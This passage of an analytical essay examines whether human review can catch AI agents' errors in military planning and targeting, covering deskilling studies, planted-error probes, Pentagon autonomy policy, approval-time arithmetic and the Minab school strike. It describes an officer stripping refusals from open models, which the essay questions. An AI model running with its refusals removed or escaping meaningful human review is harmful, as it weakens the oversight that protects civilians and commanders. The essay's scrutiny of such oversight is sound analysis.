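This training and culture probably contributed to the Navy's better record in 2003, but the circumstances also differed. Patriot crews worked under crowded skies, expected ballistic missiles and sometimes had no link to the wider network. An Aegis ship has a large crew and an experienced captain aboard. Nobody has compared crews trained in the two ways on the same equipment.

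The Navy's practices have not prevented every such accident either. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's inquiry attributed the shootdown partly to too little training with the rest of the carrier group and too little questioning within the crew. If culture does explain the Navy's earlier success, the Navy has to work constantly to maintain that culture.

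### Losing the skill to check

Hawley's point about expertise raises a problem that develops more slowly. The engineer who questions a bridge report learned how by writing such reports for years. If agents write the reports, experienced officers may get out of practice, and lieutenants may become reviewers without ever having learned the work.

The best-known evidence on the effects of lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for small growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI. The share in which doctors found at least one of these growths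 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points in so short a time would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study cannot establish that. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups may have differed in ways they could not adjust for. The centres also became busier, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Moreover, spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow visual skill, while assessing a river crossing draws on many kinds of knowledge.

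Research on airline pilots suggests that thinking skills fade more easily than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, but they had more trouble keeping track of its position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation flew struggled more with these tasks. Reviewing an agent's plan is much more like these mental tasks than like moving the controls.

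No comparable study has measured a military staff before and after it adopted AI agents. The nearest military case concerns lost training. In 2003 the US Navy replaced the initial school for new ship's officers with computer discs to study aboard ship. Two collisions that killed 17 sailors in 2017 prompted the Navy to test 164 junior officers who had already qualified on paper to take charge of a ship's bridge. It had no concerns about 27, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The Navy had no similar test from before 2003, so the size of any decline is unknown, and automation was not the main cause.

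Wilcox and Metcalf also warn that planners who depend on AI will lose their ability to think critically, but war games that lasted only hours could not have tested this.

Some skills may be safe to lose. A staff that lets software calculate march times can manage without officers who do long sums quickly, as long as its officers can still tell when an answer looks wrong. Nobody has established how much routine work a lieutenant has to do to learn this, and it could be a few dozen route assessments or several years of them.

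### Planted errors and work without the tools

Airports already use software to keep screeners alert. It inserts images of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener at once when a detected threat was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on 102 students, who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in a tenth of the real trials. Half the students also had extra trials scattered among the real ones, all containing a T and followed by feedback, while the rest had a block of extra trials in the middle. Both groups found more of the real targets than without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed very low.

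In a follow-up, students searched for both a T and an O. Planting mostly one letter helped them find that letter and did much less for the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked at no more items than before, but were drawn to items resembling the letter they had seen most often. This fits the experiments with the simulated plant, where trainees distrusted only the function that had failed. A headquarters that plants wrong grid references would mostly improve its reviewers' ability to find that kind of error. It would also need to plant missing tasks and outdated sources, and to change the mix whenever a new model began to make different mistakes.

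Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

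It would also be hard to plant enough errors. Becker and colleagues used one planted trial for every five real ones. To match that, the brigade's reviewer, who has 20,000 outputs to read, would need 4,000 planted errors. A more practical 400 would raise the share of outputs containing an error from 0.1% to about 2%, and errors would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them.

Even so, 400 planted errors would be enough to measure how often the reviewer misses them. If the reviewer missed 120, the brigade would know that the miss rate for errors of that kind was roughly 25% to 35%. The brigade could not learn this from the 20 real errors, since nobody knows how many got through. Planted errors must never reach a real order. In 1962 a training tape helped convince radar operators that a missile was on its way to Florida. To prevent a similar mistake, the software should keep a list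 of every planted error and block any order that still contains one.

Rehearsing without the tools addresses the loss of skill more directly. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. A brigade could likewise plan one exercise in four without agents. This would keep officers in practice and show what the unit could no longer do by itself, though no published trial shows how often a staff would need such practice.

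A less demanding version is to have a lieutenant estimate the bridge's limit before seeing the agent's figure. This gives the lieutenant some practice and the staff a second opinion. But the dermatologists had written down their own answers first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when the assistant's sources looked convincing. When the two figures disagree, the staff should therefore require new evidence, such as a look at the bridge, before anyone changes either figure.

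Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners "break" AI models in training, pushing them until they fail, before using them in operations. The experiments support this as long as the failures resemble those that planners will meet later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found, in *Misuse of automation*, that a failure affected people more strongly than good experiences with an aid did. But a unit would have to repeat the training after each major update and protect time for it. The brigade at Fort Polk used the hours that AI saved to rehearse and build obstacles. A commander under pressure could instead use them to plan another operation, leaving the lieutenants without practice.

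## Can a commander's authority stop errors when staffs shrink and decisions speed up?

A brigade commander can protect the lieutenants' practice time and can reject an agent's plan even when everyone else is satisfied with it. The power to reject a plan is the last safeguard before an order reaches the troops, but it is of little use to a commander who has no time to look for errors or no staff to point them out.

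### What formal authority adds

In the invented brigade, everyone knows which colonel approved the river crossing. If the bridge collapses, that colonel will have to explain how they checked it. Knowing this gives the colonel a good reason to ask when an engineer last saw the bridge.

Formal authority also creates legal duties. US military law punishes dereliction of duty, whether deliberate or negligent. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but following orders is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. An engineer whose superior demands a false inspection report can therefore refuse to sign it, and could face prosecution for signing.

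Punishment is uncertain and comes too late for the people the error harmed. After the helicopter shootdown over Iraq, the Air Force court-martialled one officer from the radar plane, and the court acquitted him. When many people each make a small mistake, as they did there, it is hard to show that one person's neglect caused the deaths. Fear of punishment can also make a headquarters less safe, because officers may hide their close calls, as Sagan found in the nuclear forces.

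An army can withdraw or retrain an AI agent that fails, but it cannot punish the agent, which has no career or liberty to lose. The law of command responsibility does not fully make up for this. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or should have known, about them. But an agent cannot commit a crime, because in law it has no guilty mind, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander was personally negligent. That would be difficult if the Pentagon had approved the software and the commander had used it in the normal way.

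### Which agents the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank the candidates.

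The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve many of these weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives this for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need their approval. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system.

| Software | Does the directive apply? | Do senior officials have to approve it? |
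|---|---|---|
| An agent that calculates march times and drafts orders | No, because it is not a weapon system | No |
| An agent that carries out a cyber operation | No | No |
| An agent that ranks targets for an officer to choose from | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system, and then as semi-autonomous | No |
| Software that chooses targets and sends drones to attack them | Yes, if it counts as a weapon system | Usually, with exceptions such as defending a ship against incoming missiles |

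Most planning agents therefore fall outside the directive. An agent that gets the bridge's weight limit wrong could kill a tank crew, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test the agent first.

Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who judges the target. An officer who picks a target from an agent's list has selected it, even if the officer studied it for only a second.

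In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Mande urge the Pentagon to extend the directive to any agent that can select and engage targets without a person, including software that commands drones. They note that the existing definition already depends on what the operator does, though people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. The extension would close a gap, but it would not cover an agent that leaves the final choice to an officer. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Read literally,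 this might include the agent with the bridge report, along with too many others for three senior officials to review.

Congress has considered more detailed requirements. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the arms-control writer Liang (2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be valuable because calculating how often a check works requires knowing about the errors it caught. Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the bill.

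The bill does not explain what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Allied rules are no more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could plausibly claim to satisfy any of these phrases with a quick review instead of a careful one.

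### Agents as subordinates

Nichols (2026), an Air Force major and cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon should treat agents as subordinates rather than tools. His model is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

A commander who delegates like this has to know what each subordinate can do, so Nichols would qualify agents on particular tasks, as armies certify crews. He cites METR's tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A person who can do the harder of two related jobs can usually do the easier one, but a commander cannot assume this about an agent.

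Commanders would then build trust by watching how agents perform when they lose contact with headquarters. This is one reason Nichols wants units to run models on their own hardware. An enemy can cut the link to a distant data centre, and a vendor dispute can end access before any fighting starts. A unit that holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can also examine and retrain it.

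Nichols accepts that agents cannot be held accountable. Tasks pass down the chain of command to them, but the commander who fielded the agents keeps all the responsibility, even for instructions that one agent gave another and no human wrote. He also accepts that a thousand agents with the same weights can fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. He replies that shared weights also help with repairs, because engineers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them.

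He proposes a one-year trial with about half a dozen officers. Each would lead a unit of ten people, including a lawyer, a technical certifying officer and five noncommissioned officers, with agents doing everything else. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber work and would not use physical force. They would record every model version, mission order, agent tasking and human intervention.

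Nichols thinks armed forces have an advantage over AI companies here. Before an operation begins, military planners routinely set limits on risk and conditions for calling it off. He contrasts this with Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

The proposal would fix a real weakness. Personnel have built hundreds of thousands of agents, and an officer who had to count them, name an owner for each and list its approved tasks would probably find some that nobody was supervising. A written stopping condition might also have helped OpenAI in July, but it works only if somebody chooses the right condition in advance and notices when it occurs.

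The qualification tests would have to be much larger than the example suggests, because an agent that succeeds only 61% of the time will still succeed six times in a row in about one of every 20 six-attempt tests.

A staff of ten could not read everything its agents did. If 50 agents each issued 100 taskings a day, ten people who spent eight hours a day only on review would have less than a minute for each of the 5,000 taskings. The unit would have to rely on its earlier tests, automatic limits and checks on samples of the record.

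Nichols edits the open models he uses to remove their refusals, which he says vendors add to limit their liability or to follow a foreign government's rules. For the Pentagon, he suggests that engineers remove refusals, train the models on the law of war, and have officials validate the result. A cyber unit has good reason to dislike a model that refuses lawful work, but a human subordinate's willingness to refuse is part of what makes formal authority safe. Nichols himself writes that respect for a chain of command requires the choice to break a rule. The validation tests would therefore need to include unlawful orders, to confirm that the edited agent still refuses them.

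His practical evidence comes from a hobby. He runs dozens of agents in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware, and he loses his own money when they fail. He says this experience does not translate to combat. His argument is a good reason to run the trial, which is the only way to find out whether the method works.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Pentagon officials have since been working to set up a command for autonomous systems, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Such a command could give agents a clearer place in the military hierarchy, though someone would still have to supervise the agents in each brigade.

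### Decisions that AI may not make

The captains at Fort Polk set a stricter limit. They write in their Modern War Institute article that their brigade did not use AI to determine the commander's intent (a short statement of what the operation must achieve and why), choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. No regulation forbade these uses. The captains believe that officers are commissioned to make such decisions and that a commander therefore cannot delegate them to a machine.

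They want units to write these limits into their standard operating procedures before an operation puts anyone under pressure. They also want a named person to validate each type of product and a system that shows which version is current. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these arrangements is worse off than one that does not adopt it.

The captains and Nichols agree that a human must set the goal and own the risk, but they disagree about when people should check the agent's work. The captains want someone to validate each product before anyone acts on it, while Nichols would test the agent first and then let it issue instructions that nobody has read. His method suits work that a unit can undo, such as a search of public records. The captains' method is much safer for an artillery mission, where a mistake is permanent.

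The captains' rule controls who writes the intent, but not everything that shapes it. Suppose the division's order tells the invented brigade to keep the bridge usable for supply trucks, and an agent leaves this out of its summary. The colonel could write every word of the intent and still get it wrong. To guard against this, the colonel or a trusted officer would have to read the division's order as well as the summary.

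One of their recommendations is also looser than their own practice. It prohibits AI from writing the commander's intent "without explicit human validation", so a commander could comply by approving a machine's draft. If the commander were tired and the draft read well, that approval would be little more than a signature.

### How long an approver has

Human approval of every strike takes time, and commanders had little of it in the Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion.

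A day has 86,400 seconds. One approver who dealt with 1,000 targets in sequence, without a break, would have 86 seconds for each. Ten cells working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each. In general,

seconds per target = 86,400 × number of cells ÷ targets per day

| Targets in a day | One approver | Ten parallel cells | Cells needed to spend an hour on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340, the campaign's average | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 15 |
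| 1,000, the first day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000, a one-day figure from a book that Kane and Chaudhry cite | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 209 |

These figures are limits rather than measurements. The military has not published how many people approved strikes, some of the vetting may predate the war, and not every target that software generates is struck. On the other hand, ten cells running around the clock would need at least twenty crews, because people need sleep.

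An officer can read a summary and confirm that the form is complete in 86 seconds. With 14 minutes, the officer can probably check a second database and look at a recent image, if one already exists. Even 14 minutes is too short to send a drone for a new image.

A headquarters can spend more time on some targets than on others. Ten cells have 240 hours between them in a day. If they spent an hour on each of the 50 most worrying targets out of 1,000, they would still have 12 minutes for each of the other 950. A single cell has only 24 hours, so it could not finish even the first 50. But if an agent chooses the 50 from a database that lists a clinic as a warehouse, the clinic will be among the 950 targets that get 12 minutes each.

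The commander can also decide whether a strike goes ahead when the time to review it runs out. Over Iraq in 1994, the F-15 pilots did not need approval before they fired, so the officer with the power to stop them ran out of time. A slow reviewer delays a strike that needs approval, but has no effect on one that proceeds unless someone objects. Requiring approval is much safer when the target is a building in a town, although a missile launcher may drive away during the delay. For a ship under missile attack, firing unless someone objects may be unavoidable.

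Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in September thought a human's approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. The arithmetic supports them when one person approves everything, but less so when a headquarters has many cells and lets them hold up a strike.

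### Smaller headquarters

More cells require more people, but some of the strongest advocates of agents want smaller staffs. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues that headquarters have grown so large that adding people brings little benefit and makes coordination harder. Large command posts are also easy to find and destroy. Their radios and computers stand out on electronic sensors, and Ukrainian forces have hit so many Russian command posts that one area became known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts".

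There is a serious argument for smaller staffs. They can move more often, which makes them harder to hit with missiles, and a staff that has been hit can't catch errors. Agents could also take over the slides and routine estimates that occupy many officers.

Jensen's team compared three designs for a staff with AI agents, which CSIS calls Networked, Relational and Adaptive. The test scenarios had China blockading Taiwan, bombarding it with missiles or invading it. The team preferred the Adaptive design, in which agents continually revise the options using doctrine, history and new data, while people keep choosing among the options and correcting them. Jensen reports that this design did better than the alternatives in every scenario, with several AI models. The Pentagon's AI office funded the research.

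Repeated feedback should give people more chances to catch an error than a single approval at the end, but it also makes approval harder to define. If a colonel approves a plan at midnight and agents revise it 40 times before dawn, the colonel has not approved the plan that the battalions receive. Software would have to highlight each important change and withhold it from the battalions until someone with authority accepted it.

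The tests compared ways of organising a staff but did not measure how many errors the people in each design caught. The CSIS team expects those people to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. A small staff will struggle to do both. It has fewer specialists to notice a mistake, and if the network goes down it has to do the work of a much larger headquarters, perhaps without recent practice. The Fort Polk captains recommend rehearsing without AI tools for this reason.

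The Army's 18th Airborne Corps is an example of how far staffs might shrink. CSET's 2024 study of the corps compares a targeting cell of about 20 people with one of more than 2,000 in 2003. The corps also set a goal of making 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours if 2,000 people did.

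That comparison exaggerates the loss, because many of the 2,000 were presumably moving information rather than judging targets, and software can move information faster and more accurately. The Army could also keep some of the people it no longer needs for that work and make them reviewers. A cell of 60, with 40 people assigned only to check, would still be tiny by the standards of 2003.

The Pentagon shows little sign of using its savings this way. It has cut specialists in civilian harm and staff who test weapons.

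### Speed and oversight in Washington

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, including rules on testing, contracting and hiring, and required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

Kane and Chaudhry support much of this and think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they also think the Pentagon has not built the staff and test facilities it needs to use AI widely. In May it raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people to evaluate the models. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste may limit how widely AI is used, because people in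 the field will avoid a model if nobody can tell them when it fails.

The 30-day rule leaves little time for the tests Nichols wants. If eight companies each released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days, and the department would usually have two or three to evaluate at once. A month may be enough to run a standard set of tests, but it is hardly enough for a brigade to learn a model's typical mistakes and retrain its reviewers to spot them.

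The June memorandum continues the policy of speed. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while also requiring AI that is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for this and provides no money. They are right about the money, but the White House did assign some of the work, giving the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days to prepare standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing risk. The memorandum also tells agencies to prevent vendors from materially modifying AI systems without the government's approval. If agencies enforce this, a unit should at least know when it needs to retest an agent.

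Its statement that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable" applies to obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not address an officer who approves a bad target or a faulty plan, so existing military law has to cover those cases.

The January strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by Responsible AI, its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the programme is now to use models without vendors' restrictions on lawful military uses. Liang describes how the Pentagon acted against Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Armed forces can reasonably argue that a company should not decide which lawful operations they may conduct. But removing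 vendors' restrictions also removes a possible outside check, so more depends on the military's own checks.

GAO found that those checks were understaffed and poorly organised. The council coordinating Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the findings. Air Force officials told GAO that they had trouble learning from other parts of the department while they built their own oversight system. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

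The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staff shortage. A fully staffed office of ten could write guidance and help units share what they learn, but it could not inspect many agents. In February the department counted 378 uses of AI, and GAO notes that those it examined included agents. A month later, personnel could start building their own agents on GenAI.mil.

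The office that tests major weapons has lost far more people. Directive 3000.09 relies on it to judge whether autonomous weapons have passed realistic tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that he estimated would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the order cut the office from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO found in a separate review that the office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is nearly six for each remaining civilian position, up from fewer than two for each civilian before the cuts. The staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel, so the actual workload may differ somewhat.

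Most planning agents would never have reached that office anyway, because they are not weapons. If a brigade receives a new model a month after its release, the brigade's own engineers will probably be the first to test it on river crossings. Each of Nichols's trial units would have an officer to certify the model before anyone relied on it. An ordinary brigade has no such post, so its commander would have to take someone off other work to do the testing.

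## What does the Minab school strike show about checks in an AI-assisted campaign?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. The US military was apparently aiming at a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same block.

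The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

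The public therefore depends mostly on what unnamed officials have told journalists. Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September, citing people involved in the unreleased investigation. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarise it. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline is stronger than its text, which lists reliance on AI as one of three causes.

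### A school in a database of military sites

The school building once belonged to the naval base. It was walled off and converted between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Bloomberg's investigation found that the walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases kept listing the whole compound as a military site.

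The New York Times (2026) suggests that the target data was outdated partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and Iran's navy was not among its top priorities. Hürriyet Daily News cites a person familiar with the military's preliminary finding, who said that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, took its coordinates from outdated data the agency supplied. An entry that few people use can stay wrong for years without causing trouble, but this one became dangerous when President Trump made Iran's navy a main target of the war.

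According to Bloomberg, one analyst did notice the change. This met most of the conditions for a good check, because the change was visible, the analyst judged it from images instead of the old entry, and there were almost seven years in which to act. But in 2019 the analyst recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, so the finding never reached the officials who chose targets or anyone else with the authority to correct the target list.

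Other people warned about old data in general. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence on targets in Iran, and they believed this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A general warning is easy to ignore because it does not identify which of a thousand targets is wrong. Software could have shown which targets to check first by sorting the list by the date of the last confirmed image, and it could have held the oldest entries until someone looked again. The rule about recent surveys in the bridge example works the same way.

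Two more reviews normally come before a strike like this one, according to former military officials interviewed for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In the first, military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's list of targets, which the United States has built up over decades. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. In the second, reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they see something odd, they can send it for analysis by computer-vision software, which compares old and new satellite images in fine detail.

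It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The procedure has a weakness because the software runs the comparison only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer who saw a recent image without an older one beside it would have had little reason to suspect anything. The more powerful check was therefore least likely to run on the errors that looked most normal. Running the comparison on every fixed target would have taken computing time, but it would not have depended on someone becoming suspicious first.

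Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters often have to work with outdated imagery. He said that what an intelligence agency supplies is "just the start", and he called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. Bryant lost his job in the cuts to civilian-harm staff and has criticised them since, but his point about doctrine does not depend on that criticism. If he is right, doctrine already contained a safeguard against stale data, and either nobody applied it to this building or somebody applied it badly.

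The lawyers and the final reviewers probably worked from the same outdated entry, which would make Minab a common-cause failure.

### The civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon used to have teams that were well suited to catching this kind of error. After strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a 2019 law ordering the Pentagon to reduce such deaths, and the Biden administration set up a civilian-harm programme. According to Michigan Public (2026), the programme's teams worked with commanders on planning and made sure that targets were military sites. The programme's plan also called for red teams to challenge the assumptions behind an operation, partly to prevent mistaken identifications.

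According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Few such officials remained by then. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the civilian-harm programme once had about 200 people, and Erfan puts the number at fewer than 20 after the cuts. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, as saying that its own team fell from ten people to one. Central Command restored a handful of posts during the war. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which lends specialists and training to the commands, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

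The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) described in May how this happened. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed to abolish or heavily cut the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme broke down anyway. Its steering committee last met in December 2024. The Army stopped all its civilian-harm work, including funding for red-team instructors and a shared incident database. An official at one combatant command (one of the Pentagon's largest operational headquarters) said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

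Formal authority did not protect this safeguard, because each office could reasonably wait for a decision from above, and staff left during the wait. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands warned the inspector general that losing these staff would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The Joint Staff's vice director disputed several of the inspector general's findings and wanted the report to state that the department's components still met their legal duties.

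A full team might still have missed the school. The programme was unfinished even before the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and the steering committee tracked progress poorly. The wrong entry also went uncorrected while Central Command had its ten specialists. Those specialists may never have had reason to look at Minab in peacetime, since the list had been built up over decades and most of its entries would never matter.

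They would have had enough time, though. Ten people working eight hours a day and spending an hour on each target could have checked 1,000 targets in about two and a half working weeks. One person would have needed 125 working days. The military had been compiling its list for much longer than either, so a full team could have started with fixed sites in towns well before the order to attack. This is the strongest reason to think the cuts mattered, but it doesn't prove that they did.

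*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff* also describes AI tools that were introduced as staff left. The center added its data on civilians to an existing Army AI platform to create a prototype assistant for analysing the civilian surroundings of an operation. In one Army exercise, the assistant cut the time for these assessments by 97%. The center also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of the civilians around them, which one defence official called a better layer of protection.

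The article does not establish that the Pentagon replaced its reviewers with AI, though the headline could suggest it. The specialists built the assistant themselves, and nothing in the article places it at Central Command before the strike. The inspector general attributes the cuts to proposals and budgets and does not mention AI taking over the work. The 97% result from the exercise measures speed. Cutting an assessment from hours to a few minutes is a real gain if the assessment identifies the playground, but the result does not show whether it would.

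### AI's part in the strike

Maven is not an autonomous agent, and people decided to attack the base at Minab. Maven's language model, Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises documents, according to Albergotti. *The New York Times* reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest.

This seems to conflict with Kane and Chaudhry's account, in which Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be partly in wording, because moving a site from a list of many thousands to the top of that day's list could be called either generating a target or sorting. If software did this at Minab, it helped decide when the school was struck, but the mistaken belief that the building was military predated the campaign by several years.

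Albergotti's sources go further and blame human intelligence analysts, who they say missed subtle changes in the images and public information about a school on the site, or failed to put that information into the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thinks an AI system would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more material than a human-led system and a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster.

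The first half of that argument agrees with everything reported since, but the second half depends on what data the software can access. A model with internet access might have found the school in seconds, while the same model with only the target database would have described a naval compound in fluent prose, with a reference. Much of Albergotti's article also describes how targeting usually works, and it was published less than three weeks after the strike, so it could not take account of what the investigators later told Bloomberg.

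They said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab. It did not. Skitka's team would call this an error of omission, although the automation in their experiments was supposed to give a warning. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that statement describes what the software could do in February, some staff were relying on Maven for a check it could not perform.

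Wrongly believing that the software checks for a problem is more worrying than relying on a check that sometimes fails. People can allow for a warning system that they know misses one problem in five, but if they wrongly believe they have a warning system, they will always take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The mistaken belief is also easier to fix, because a one-page statement of what the software does and does not check, which every reviewer reads before a campaign, would have corrected it. It is unknown how many people held this belief or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

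Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This is fair as a statement about the wrong entry, because other people created the entry and others failed to correct it. But the company has claimed a larger influence on the campaign as a whole. In March its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced" by AI, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Work that had taken staff hours took minutes in Palantir's Maven, and investigators gave this speed as part of the reason for the missing scrutiny.

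After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or anything that should rule the target out. This suggests that Palantir considers the check practical. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because companies often add safety features after accidents they did not cause.

Whether the function would have saved the school depends on its sources. If it reads only the file reviewers have already seen, it can find only contradictions within that file, and the Minab file may not have contained any. To catch the error, it would need the analyst's note from the unconnected system, recent images or a public map. The function could also make staff more dependent on Maven. Those who wrongly assumed that Maven was checking for stale data will now have better grounds to assume so, and less reason to open the images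 themselves.

### Failed, removed or outrun

These accounts support three explanations. The safeguards may have been in place and failed, the Pentagon may have removed the ones that would have worked, or the campaign may have moved too fast for them.

| Check | Best explanation so far | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
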